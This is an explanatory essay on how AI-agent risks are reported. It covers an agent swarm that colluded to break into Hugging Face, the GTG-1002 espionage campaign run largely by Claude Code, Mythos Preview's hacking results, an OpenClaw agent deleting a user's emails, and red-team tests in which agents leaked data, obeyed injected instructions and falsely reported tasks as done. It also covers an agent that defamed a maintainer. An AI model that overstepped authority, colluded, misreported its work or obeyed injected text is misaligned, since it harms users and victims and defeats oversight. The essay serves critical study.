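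METR acknowledges most of the weaknesses in its account. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators feared that its summaries exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. This makes the anecdotes more doubtful than the number of messages. One researcher also mentioned that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents. If so, their teamwork was less spontaneous than it looked, but the terms agreed with OpenAI excluded that question from the inquiry.

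### Whether anyone can switch off a swarm

Part of the fear is that no one can switch a swarm off. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark quoted researchers who had studied computer worms driven by AI agents. Such a worm copies itself from machine to machine, and the researchers warned that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop it. Clark thought people might have to release their own agents to work like white blood cells.

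The July agents were easier to stop because they ran on OpenAI's computers and communicated mainly through one store. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then or stopped soon after. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs. The attack then died down, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

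But what happened the week before is less reassuring. Agents had already been using the store to communicate in June, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced it, which erased their messages. The next agents started work on the evening of 7 July and were exchanging messages within about 20 hours, though they had no notes from which to learn that this was possible. OpenAI could end a particular group, but it had reason to expect another as long as it ran similar models under similar conditions.

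### Three "civilizations"

On 29 August, three days after METR's report came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, a plain-English essay about the hack that spread widely. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel described three autonomous civilizations of agents that rose and fell in turn. He compared the agent that opened the main board to Philip of Macedon, and the newcomer with the larger budget to Philip's son, Alexander the Great. The breaks between civilizations presumably match interruptions such as the loss of the messages on 6 July.

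The comparison explains the handover well, since Alexander also inherited what his father had built, but it misleads elsewhere. METR's investigators found that the agent Patel calls Alexander was not a main coordinator of the attack, so the name wrongly suggests that it led the attack. Patel's second civilization, the one with Philip in it, was in decline within four days. In a newsletter essay that he labels as AI-assisted, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that such analogies usually go wrong in this way. They start from a real resemblance, and writers then add details that fit the genre but aren't supported by the evidence.

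Gizmodo reported objections to the essay from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that AI will never be conscious. He objected that it could "distract attention from the lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols" at OpenAI, and that readers who come to see human qualities in software with no inner experience may conclude that it is conscious and deserves legal rights.

Seth's criticism applies best to particular phrases. Patel described the agents as "giddy with excitement" and speculated about a "human-subjective-week" of frustration, which implies that someone experienced the week. Rao, who defends some of the talk about organisation, thinks Seth's criticism is strongest here. One agent did write "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the board. But a model trained on human writing can produce an exclamation whether or not it feels anything, so the words are poor evidence of excitement.

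Patel defended his language in an addendum. He wrote that if he met an alien species behaving like this, he would not hesitate to call its "collective" a civilization. He also argued that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words for intention, motivation and collaboration. This is a reasonable defence of "assigned" and "collaborated", which a reader can check against the messages, but not of "giddy".

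The word "sacrificed", which Patel repeated in the addendum, is harder to judge. Some agents did give up their chance of completing a task so that others could learn something, but the recruiters chose agents with little left to lose. One recruiter told its target that there would be "NO scoring value loss", because the target had already seen an answer that the agents thought would disqualify it. The reporter for Gizmodo admitted using "groupthink" and "altruism" in earlier coverage of the hack simply because such words make the story easier to tell. In November, the podcast notes for The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* still directed listeners to Patel's version.

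### What "1,200 agents" counts

METR's investigators identified two models behind the 1,200 agents in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased internal model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers who hear of 1,200 agents may instead picture 1,200 different systems. Eryk Salvaggio objects to this picture in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, where he writes that the number means "one model, run 1,200 times", though this simplifies slightly by leaving out the second model.

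A model is, in effect, a large file of numbers fixed by training. A company can run the same file thousands of times in parallel, and each run produces its own record of text. The runs diverge because their tasks and the results of their actions differ, and because a model usually picks its next word partly by chance. METR's figure is the number of these runs. They are like the games of a chess program playing 1,200 at once, which all show the same style of play even though the positions differ.

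How much the difference matters depends on how alike the runs are. Suppose a single attempt at a break-in has a 1 percent chance of success. If 100 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If all 100 succeed or fail together for the same reason, the chance is still 1 percent. For copies of one model, the chance is somewhere in between. Cybernetic Forests notes that the copies may catch an error that one alone would have missed, or they may all make the same error. The agents' shared error about the scorer looks like an example of the latter.

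The 90 percent rate of joining the attack mostly shows how two models behave under those conditions, because the 480 agents that joined were all copies of those models. It is weaker evidence about agents in general than 480 people separately deciding to join a burglary would be about people in general. Even the copies did not all behave the same way, since a few declined.

Salvaggio's point weakens the claim that a society had formed, but it gives much less reason to doubt the danger. A break-in needs only one success, and when one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, it posted them for all the others. Being alike may even have helped the agents cooperate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same model. Criminals have long used botnets, which are networks of hijacked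 computers, and these do harm even though all the computers run the same program.

The messages also changed what individual agents did. Rao takes an example from OpenAI's account, in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to approve the attack. The first agent might well have held back if it had been working alone.

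The sameness makes one remedy simpler, because a developer that corrects a model corrects every future copy of it, whereas 1,200 unrelated systems would each need a separate correction. Another remedy is to treat any storage that several agents can write to as a channel between them, and to monitor or divide it. Salvaggio himself considers the behaviour worth worrying about. He prefers the term "stochastic flock" because "swarm" and "hivemind" suggest that the group has a mind, and he holds the people who ran the test responsible.

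### Agents asking strangers for work

By October, swarms were a regular topic of AI commentary. The podcast host Liron Shapira included a segment called "From Chatbot to Agent to Swarm" in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, and linked to a TechCrunch story about an agent message board on a German wiki. An audience used to such stories could mistake any group of agents doing the same odd thing for another swarm.

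One group of AI agents had been writing to strangers since the summer. On 12 August, Toby Ord, a researcher in Britain, posted a picture of an email and asked whether other people were hearing from AI agents that said they might die soon without help. In the week of 7 September, a public radio programme in San Francisco received a story pitch from "Driel", which had no work samples because it was "an AI agent, days old".

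The programme's technology reporter, NeEddra James, looked into it for KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026). Driel came from iLands, a platform where agents do small jobs for tokens and go dormant when they run out. As far as James could tell, a bug had led many agents to conclude wrongly that their tokens were about to run out. Carl Brown, a software engineer, told her that an agent in this position keeps trying the model's suggestions until its tokens are gone. These agents had their own email addresses, so they could try writing to strangers.

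James did not report any contact between the agents, and the fault would explain the wave of emails without it. Many agents ran on the same platform and met the same false shortage, so they reacted in similar ways at about the same time. To a recipient like Ord, this would look much like a coordinated campaign. Investigators can tell the two apart by looking for messages between the agents. METR's investigators had tens of thousands of such messages.

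The explanation is tentative and may not account for the email that prompted the investigation. Driel's pitch was about being locked out of a room and did not mention running out of tokens. James could only suggest that perhaps Driel "just wanted to make some radio".

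## The weapon in the hands of criminals and states

Many people who work in computer security worry more about blackmailers, foreign intelligence services and others who mean harm than about cases like Driel's, in which nobody was trying to harm the radio programme. They see people as the danger, and agents as tools that let those people do much more. Their concern doesn't depend on a theory of why a machine might disobey, because the attackers and their motives already exist.

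In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Michael Sulmeyer (2026), a former American assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, argues that real cyberattacks have rarely had broad or lasting effects, although governments have long described cyber weapons as instruments of strategy. He gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules get in their way, and they can't assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most, and that AI agents will relieve it.

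The shortage has protected industrial equipment in particular. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis from November 2026, notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme took years to prepare and needed a physical replica of the centrifuges. Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, says hackers can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents. Operators often protected such equipment poorly because it was hard to attack.

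### GTG-1002

The main case for this storyline became public on 13 November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days banning accounts and notifying those affected. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

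According to Anthropic, the agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work. People picked the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. Between approvals the agent mostly worked alone. In one example, it spent one to four hours trying to get into a network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

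On those figures, one operator could keep between 6 and 120 such agents running. The upper end is probably far too high, because the agent often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. A person had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied mainly on free tools made for security testers and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less wealthy groups could now potentially attack on this scale. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, agreed that Russian criminals or North Korean cryptocurrency thieves could run a similar campaign, but said only the speed was new. Defenders know common tools best, which may help explain why so few of the 30 attempts are known to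 have succeeded.

In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Sulmeyer warned that it was "a very small step" from this campaign to asking a model to find vulnerable hospitals and take them offline. The step is small technically, but a gang that wants a ransom has different motives from a spy who wants to stay hidden, and criminals were already attacking hospitals without agents.

### Who did 90 percent of what

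Some retellings dropped Anthropic's qualifications. Nguyen wrote in *Scaling Intelligence*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the AI did 80 to 90 percent "of the work", leaving out the word "tactical". The word matters because tactical work excludes choosing a victim and deciding to attack, which take little time but determine who gets hurt. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, opens by describing an attack on roughly 30 "Western" targets under minimal human supervision. Anthropic had said only that the targets were in several countries, and the essay's opening doesn't mention that few of the intrusions succeeded.

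Anthropic encouraged some of this. The summary of its report calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", while later pages list the points at which people had to approve the next step. Both can be accurate, since the agent performed most of the steps and people made most of the important decisions. A reporter's account of who ran the attack will depend on whether they count steps or decisions.

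Security researchers' more basic complaint was that outsiders couldn't check the figure. Anthropic says it analysed the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain what the figure is a percentage of. The report names no victims and contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that would let other companies search their own systems for the same intruder. One critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that Anthropic had spent the whole piece on how its AI could help intruders and given defenders little.

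News outlets soon covered these doubts as a story in their own right. Ars Technica published *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* asked German readers whether the account was true. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, some researchers suspected marketing, since a report of a dangerous attack also advertises a capable product. The computer scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta, his employer at the time, had published open models.

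The report partly counters the charge that it is marketing. An advertisement would be unlikely to mention that Claude invents passwords, or that most of the confirmed facts concern its misuse. Anthropic also says it continues to release such models because defenders need the same abilities, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the case. But neither point provides the missing evidence. It is plausible that a group used Claude for espionage, and the speed of the requests supports heavy automation, but the exact share of the work that was automated is Anthropic's estimate.

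Later reports suggest that such misuse has happened more than once. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. That count doesn't measure how much the groups' agents did without human help.

### Mythos Preview and the move to national security

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the model had found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase so that they could repair their systems.

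GTG-1002 was a spying operation against real organisations, with suspects and victims. The Mythos Preview news was an announcement of test results, showing what the model could do in the hands of someone who didn't yet have it. Nguyen treated the two as a pair, "two bolts of lightning" in six months, and so did *Cyberwar's New Frontier*. The pairing suggests a single escalating attack, although only GTG-1002 was an attack.

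Many of the people writing about Mythos came from defence and diplomacy. Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, wrote in Fortune under a headline claiming that Mythos could "hack nearly anything" (*Former national cyber director*, 2026). The columnist Thomas Friedman opened *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* by wondering whether history would remember 7 April for the bombs that America had postponed dropping on Iran or for the model. An article in War on the Rocks compared Mythos to the atomic bomb and said it would give nearly anyone a power to coerce that only the strongest governments had held.

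The comparison with the nuclear bomb conveys how quickly a single invention can upset military planning. But it leaves out the point that matters most for policy, which is that a model can help to fix the flaws it finds. Copying a model is also far easier than building a bomb, so controls designed for uranium may not work.

The best independent evidence in the coverage came from AISI's tests. Foreign Policy reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a full network, though with "some cyber capability limitations". Mythos also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. Within two sentences, CSIS moved from that result to large-scale attacks by terrorist organisations and individuals.

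The results justify concern about what a skilled attacker could do with the model, but they don't support the claim that it can hack nearly anything. It failed more than a quarter of the puzzles, which were designed to be solvable, and a well-maintained network may have no way in. The results are also little evidence of what terrorists or lone amateurs could do, since they would still have to get hold of the model, choose a target and avoid being caught.

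By early May the White House had called in the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. According to University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, the government proposed compulsory vetting before release, modelled on the approval of medicines. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then issued a joint warning, quoted in the title of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Timeline Is Months, Not Years*.

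Sulmeyer gave a longer deadline in a passage from Foreign Affairs that The Week quoted in August, writing that the United States might have only "nine to 12 months" to protect its critical infrastructure from AI-powered attacks. The deadline appears to depend on how soon rivals such as China obtain similar tools, not on how long the repairs would take. If the repairs take five years, even twelve months is too short, and it makes sense to start with the power stations and hospitals that matter most.

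### The race with China

In one version of the story, the attacker is China, and safety depends on staying ahead of it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming* that whoever has the better model first can find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. He reasons that American defenders had about seven months to do this, because China's best models were that far behind.

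The Azerbaijani site Minval Politika summarizes a *Foreign Affairs* essay which says Chinese hackers already have access to American communications, energy and transport networks. According to the essay, the Chinese state also controls its own infrastructure much more tightly than the United States does, so Beijing can attack with more confidence that it would withstand retaliation. The essay predicts that AI will widen this gap, and recommends that developers and utilities test power stations with the best models before an enemy does.

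Journalists used the race frame long before Mythos. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched American news from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. It counted 1,702 uses of a competition frame and 480 of a "killer robots" frame. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the study's four frames. The competition count also includes rivalry between companies, so it overstates how often readers encountered an arms race between states. Defence Matters later used the race frame in its coverage of McGuire's article, noting that Washington increasingly treated AI competition as a security contest centred on hacking.

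Estimates of America's AI lead over China vary widely. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts it at six to nine months. He thinks it could be nearer 18 if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models (training their own models on the output of American ones). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has narrowed to two or three months, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Chhabra works for a company that would benefit from a crackdown on distillation, while the Asia Society piece argues against relying on export controls. The gap in hacking ability may also differ from the gap in general ability.

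The Week cited a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials were worried about Mythos and its potential as "an offensive weapon". They saw the model as an American weapon that might be used against them, while Washington saw it as a defensive tool that China would soon copy and misuse. The Bloomberg report describes officials' worries, not a public statement, so it can't show how Chinese state media presented the model to their own audience.

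In June Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. American readers could take this as confirming McGuire's warning, but it is also a company founder's boast about a future product. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* points out that such a model would frighten Beijing too, which the race variant tends to ignore, and considers whether the Chinese government would license the model, lock it down or let it spread.

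### The attacks that followed

Some of what the storyline predicts had happened by the summer. In August the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned of attacks on Siemens controllers that run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries. They called this "an active threat" and said AI had cut the skill and time needed to write the attack programs. TechRadar's headline, *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, focused on AI. The agencies wrote of "AI-assisted development", in which people use AI to write tools, and this doesn't require an agent that attacks by itself. They recommended disconnecting the controllers from the internet and updating their software, which would be good advice even if the attackers hadn't used AI.

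In October, hackers interfered with refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and reportedly starting fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* used the attack to introduce a warning about AI, then acknowledged that there was no confirmed evidence that AI was involved. The attack shows that hacking poorly protected machines can cause physical damage, but the connection to agents is speculation.

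Orange Cyberdefense, a security company whose head of research spoke to the Financial Times, recorded about 1,500 extortion attacks in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Antena 3. Some of the attackers in 2026 may have used AI tools, but Orange found no automated attack run by AI. If the pace continues, 2026 will end with about 10,000 attacks, 41 percent more than in 2025. Attacks grew by an average of about 36 percent a year over the previous five years, so AI has not yet produced an obvious break in the trend.

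Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, argues that criminals gain nothing from sophistication for its own sake and won't pay to develop zero-days while they can trick someone into handing over a password. They mostly use AI to write phishing messages. But he suspects states such as China, Russia and the US of stockpiling their best methods. If he is right, Orange's extortion figures reveal little about the most dangerous attackers, because they don't include methods that nobody has used.

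The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that agents will probably help even skilled attackers less than people fear. Automation may make an attack faster without making it better, because offence depends on deception and creativity, while AI is stronger at the detection that defenders need. The GTG-1002 case fits this view, since the model invented findings and only a handful of attacks succeeded, but that model was older and weaker than Mythos.

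### Who should have the model

If people are the danger, the danger grows as more of them get access. The entrepreneur Steve Blank expected that within months amateurs would have tools once reserved for states, and in *Anthropic Mythos* (Blank, 2026) he was certain it would take less than a year. The remedies that follow are to restrict who gets the model, strengthen defences in the meantime, and keep one's own country ahead, but these are less compatible than they sound.

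Restricting access to a model gives defenders time, but it doesn't fully contain the model's capabilities. According to Just Security, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months. An article in War on the Rocks cited Anthropic's estimate that others would catch up in six to 18 months. The value of restriction therefore depends on the repairs that defenders complete before then.

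Restricting access also shuts out many defenders, including allied governments. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the restrictions are excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as locked out and having to choose between aligning with America or China and coordinating with one another. A country might offer an AI company public data or energy in return for access. That would make the country safer from hackers but more dependent on the company.

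That dependence can weaken America's lead. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* argues that as other governments come to see access to American models as revocable, China can offer them models to run on their own computers. The article disputes that downloading a model makes a country sovereign, and warns that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors. But a government that can't get the American model may accept that risk.

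### Open models for defenders

The sharpest disagreement is over open models, which developers publish so that anyone can download and run them. A water company could use one without sending its network plans to an outside company or waiting to be granted access. A criminal could also use one, and nobody could revoke his access.

The GTG-1002 case supports both sides of the debate over open models. The group used a closed model, so closing a model doesn't stop spies from using it. But Anthropic could see the requests, ban the accounts and warn the victims because the model ran on its own systems. If the group had downloaded an open model of similar ability, the victims might have learned of the campaign much later or not at all.

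Defenders of openness reply that American restrictions leave foreign open models available. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open models cedes ground to China, whose GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. If an attacker can download GLM 5.2, restricting a similar American model mainly affects people who obey the restriction. This argument is much weaker for a model like Mythos, which no open model yet matches at hacking. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in the months after a breakthrough and weakens as open models catch up.

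A compromise is to release the defensive tools and not the model. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the American government give water systems and electric utilities money and technical help, and make some of the tools they need open-source. This would reach defenders who were unlikely to join Glasswing. It requires separating defensive tools from offensive ones, which is difficult because an intruder can use the same program as a system's owner to find its flaws.

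Better tools also caused problems, because by November organisations were discovering flaws faster than they could safely repair them. American officials blamed rushed software updates for failures that cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries, halted all US air traffic and disrupted a classified NSA network. Many people assumed the country was under attack, and conspiracy theories about coordinated cyberterrorism continued after Donald Trump told Fox News everyone should relax. He had dismissed the national cyber director by the next day.

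## The assistant that is tricked or makes a mess

In the most everyday storyline about agents, a useful assistant has more access than it needs and mistakenly deletes its owner's data, leaks a secret or obeys a stranger.

This storyline is about harm that is already happening to ordinary people and firms because of weaknesses that security specialists have long understood. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that the concerns were "pretty classic ones". Owners may give an agent more authority than they realise, and attackers can exploit that authority.

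Many of the stories in early 2026 were about OpenClaw, a free program that runs an agent on the user's computer. It connects a language model of the user's choice to email, files, calendars and chat apps. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a warning to users in Thailand, dates the program's launch to November 2025. By April the project claimed more than three million users. The security company Trend Micro argued that agents in general carry these risks, but that OpenClaw increases them by letting users grant any permission without an enforced security check.

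### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known deletion story is about Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose case Krueger had counted as evidence of rogue AI. For weeks she had let OpenClaw sort a small test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her real one and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". According to TechBriefly (2026), it had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she stopped it.

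Yue herself gave a mundane explanation, which Willison reproduced. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the software compresses earlier text because the model can work with only a limited amount at a time. Her instruction was lost in the process. If she is right, the agent didn't defy her rule, because the rule was no longer in the text it was working from. That doesn't explain why her later messages telling it to stop had no effect.

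News outlets mostly presented the incident as a story of disobedience. The Daily Star's headline was *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The word "rogue" also appears in the title of the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the agent "ignored her commands". Gizmodo reported that Yue lost her "entire inbox". PC Gamer instead focused on the user's carelessness, blaming a "rookie error".

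Fortune (2026) wrote that for one day Yue was the most talked-about person at Meta. Her job probably explains much of the attention, since an accountant who lost 200 emails the same way would have been a much smaller story. Her case is also more informative because she knew the risks, had tried the agent on something unimportant and had given it a clear rule. But the rule was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. If the mail program itself had required her to click a button before each deletion, compaction would not have mattered.

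### Twenty researchers and six agents

Anecdotes like Yue's depend on what the owner happened to notice. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to document such failures in a laboratory. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four using the open model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, storage that lasted between conversations and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to "break" them.

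Attempts to trick the agents often succeeded. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine. Another disclosed a Social Security number, bank details and medical information from its owner's mail. In a third case, an agent accepted an impostor as its owner and let the impostor take over its files. Agents also reported several tasks as complete when they weren't.

The study was designed to show that such failures can happen and does not estimate how often they do. Researchers spent two weeks trying to break the assistants, which criminals might do but ordinary users don't. The agents were also less independent than their reputation suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to act alone. Bugs in OpenClaw's scheduling may partly explain this, but the pattern continued after an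 update fixed some of them.

On the study's website, Shapira (2026) lists six cases in which agents behaved well, alongside ten vulnerabilities. One agent repeatedly refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Another noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and a second agent, and warned the other agent. The paper treats several of these cases as failed attempts because the attacks didn't work. Shapira objects on the website that this "inverts the finding", since the agents "got it right".

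### How a mail program became an inbox

In the study's first case, Natalie Shapira gave an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep it secret from its owner. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked her to.

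The reset cut Ash off from its mail until its owner reinstalled the software, but it did not delete any of the mail. The mailbox was on the email provider's website, where the owner could still see the message that Ash claimed to have deleted.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) covered the study in April, in a story that Gulf News ran as *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats*. AFP reported "a dozen potentially dangerous actions", from "deleting an email inbox" to sharing personal information. If the deleted inbox refers to Ash, the messages were never actually lost. AFP mentioned that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed, but left out that the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, that a person had twice approved the reset, and that the agents had resisted some attacks.

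Soon after describing the study, AFP quoted a security expert who said of agents, "you have no control over what they'll do". The study's agents that kept asking for instructions are poor evidence for that claim. Khaleej Times ran the same story as *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026), under a line crediting the findings to "an IT security company", although most of the study's authors work at universities.

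Some of the exaggeration began with the researchers. The paper describes Ash as "blowing up its own mail server", and the website describes it as destroying the "entire mail server". Northeastern University, where Shapira works, announced that agents could be manipulated into "erasing entire email servers". A reporter who relied on these summaries could easily conclude that the messages were gone.

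Other outlets were more precise without making the story dull. In its headline, The Decoder wrote that the agent had "nuked its own mail client and called it fixed", which describes both the damage and the false report. Futurism was more alarmed but still told readers that the agent had disabled the program only "after being pushed to find an alternative".

### Hidden instructions as news

*Agents of Chaos* also contains a well-documented case of prompt injection. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" and keep it in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added harmful instructions. Ash followed them and tried to shut down other agents and remove people from the chat server. It also passed the altered document on to other agents. An owner watching only the chat might not have known why Ash was doing this.

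In other tests, the same agent rejected more than 14 attempted injections, which fits Schneier and Raghavan's view that models are getting better at resisting them. But according to Shapira, no improvement in the model will stop an agent from trusting a document that someone else controls. That is probably too strong, because a better model might reject a document that suddenly tells it to shut down neighbouring agents. Still, an attacker can keep trying, so it is safer to limit what the agent can do after it reads something from a stranger.

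Prompt injection is harder to turn into a news story than a deleted inbox, because the failure may not be visible and the victim may never find out. Much of the coverage therefore consists of warnings. In Digital Watch's *Security warning issued over OpenClaw AI agent*, Chinese officials warn that hidden text on a website "may cause" an agent to reveal confidential information. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw and the Growing Security Risks of Agentic AI* calls such attacks a "more subtle threat" than a direct attack on the program. Neither article makes clear whether such an attack has ever happened.

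AFP had better evidence from Unit 42, the research division of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which had found instructions for agents hidden on websites, including one telling any agent that read it to "delete your database". AFP also reported hidden instructions in some "skills", the downloadable files that give an OpenClaw agent new abilities. This shows that people had started trying such attacks outside the laboratory, though AFP didn't report that anyone had lost a database.

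### The agent as a risky employee

The network company F5 wrote that OpenClaw's users had "effectively hired a 24/7 digital employee" to work without oversight. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who led a study of misbehaving agents for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), called agents "slightly untrustworthy junior employees right now" in the Guardian and worried about what they might become in six to 12 months. In the same article, a co-founder of Irregular, the testing contractor in the summer's incidents, described AI as a new form of "insider risk". In computer security, an insider is someone who can do damage with access that the organisation gave them.

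Comparing an agent to a new employee is useful because firms already know how to limit the damage a new employee can do. They grant only the access the job requires, keep records and have a colleague approve large payments. These measures also work for agents. The comparison also shows how an outsider can exploit an insider. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks told AFP that attackers who get into a company's systems immediately go to its internal agent and query it for more information.

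The comparison with a junior employee works less well for judgement. Most junior employees know who their boss is, but according to Shapira, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* let conversation establish who had authority, so a stranger who was confident or persistent enough could acquire it. People fall for impostors too, but an employee who has been fooled once will usually remember, whereas Yue's agent lost a rule in the middle of a job. Shapira and colleagues also doubt that their agents could reliably tell when a task was beyond them and hand it back, as a nervous trainee can.

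Employers also rely on the threat of dismissal or prosecution to discourage theft, but that threat has no effect on a program. The word "untrustworthy" also suggests disloyalty, and an owner who suspects disloyalty will look for a motive when it would be better to check the permissions first. F5's tireless worker is also idealised, because the agents in the study often got stuck during set-up and people had to install software for them.

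### Scott Shambaugh and the "human controller"

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, could not find out who was responsible for the agent that attacked him, whereas an employee's misconduct can usually be traced to an employer. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the library. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". The volunteers reserve such tasks for human beginners, so Shambaugh rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him, and later published an apology. This was another of Krueger's three incidents.

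The operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a "social experiment", The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator would usually reply with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

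The agent's personality came from a file called SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It also included an instruction not to be obnoxious. It is unclear who wrote which lines, because OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 percent that its operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that the writer was a person posing as an agent. His evidence that the agent acted without direction includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them. But the numbers are his own estimates, and nobody can verify what an anonymous operator says. Each possibility fits a different storyline. An undirected attack would be a blunder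 by a badly supervised assistant, a directed one would make the agent a weapon, and one written by a person posing as an agent would be another hoax like the one on Moltbook.

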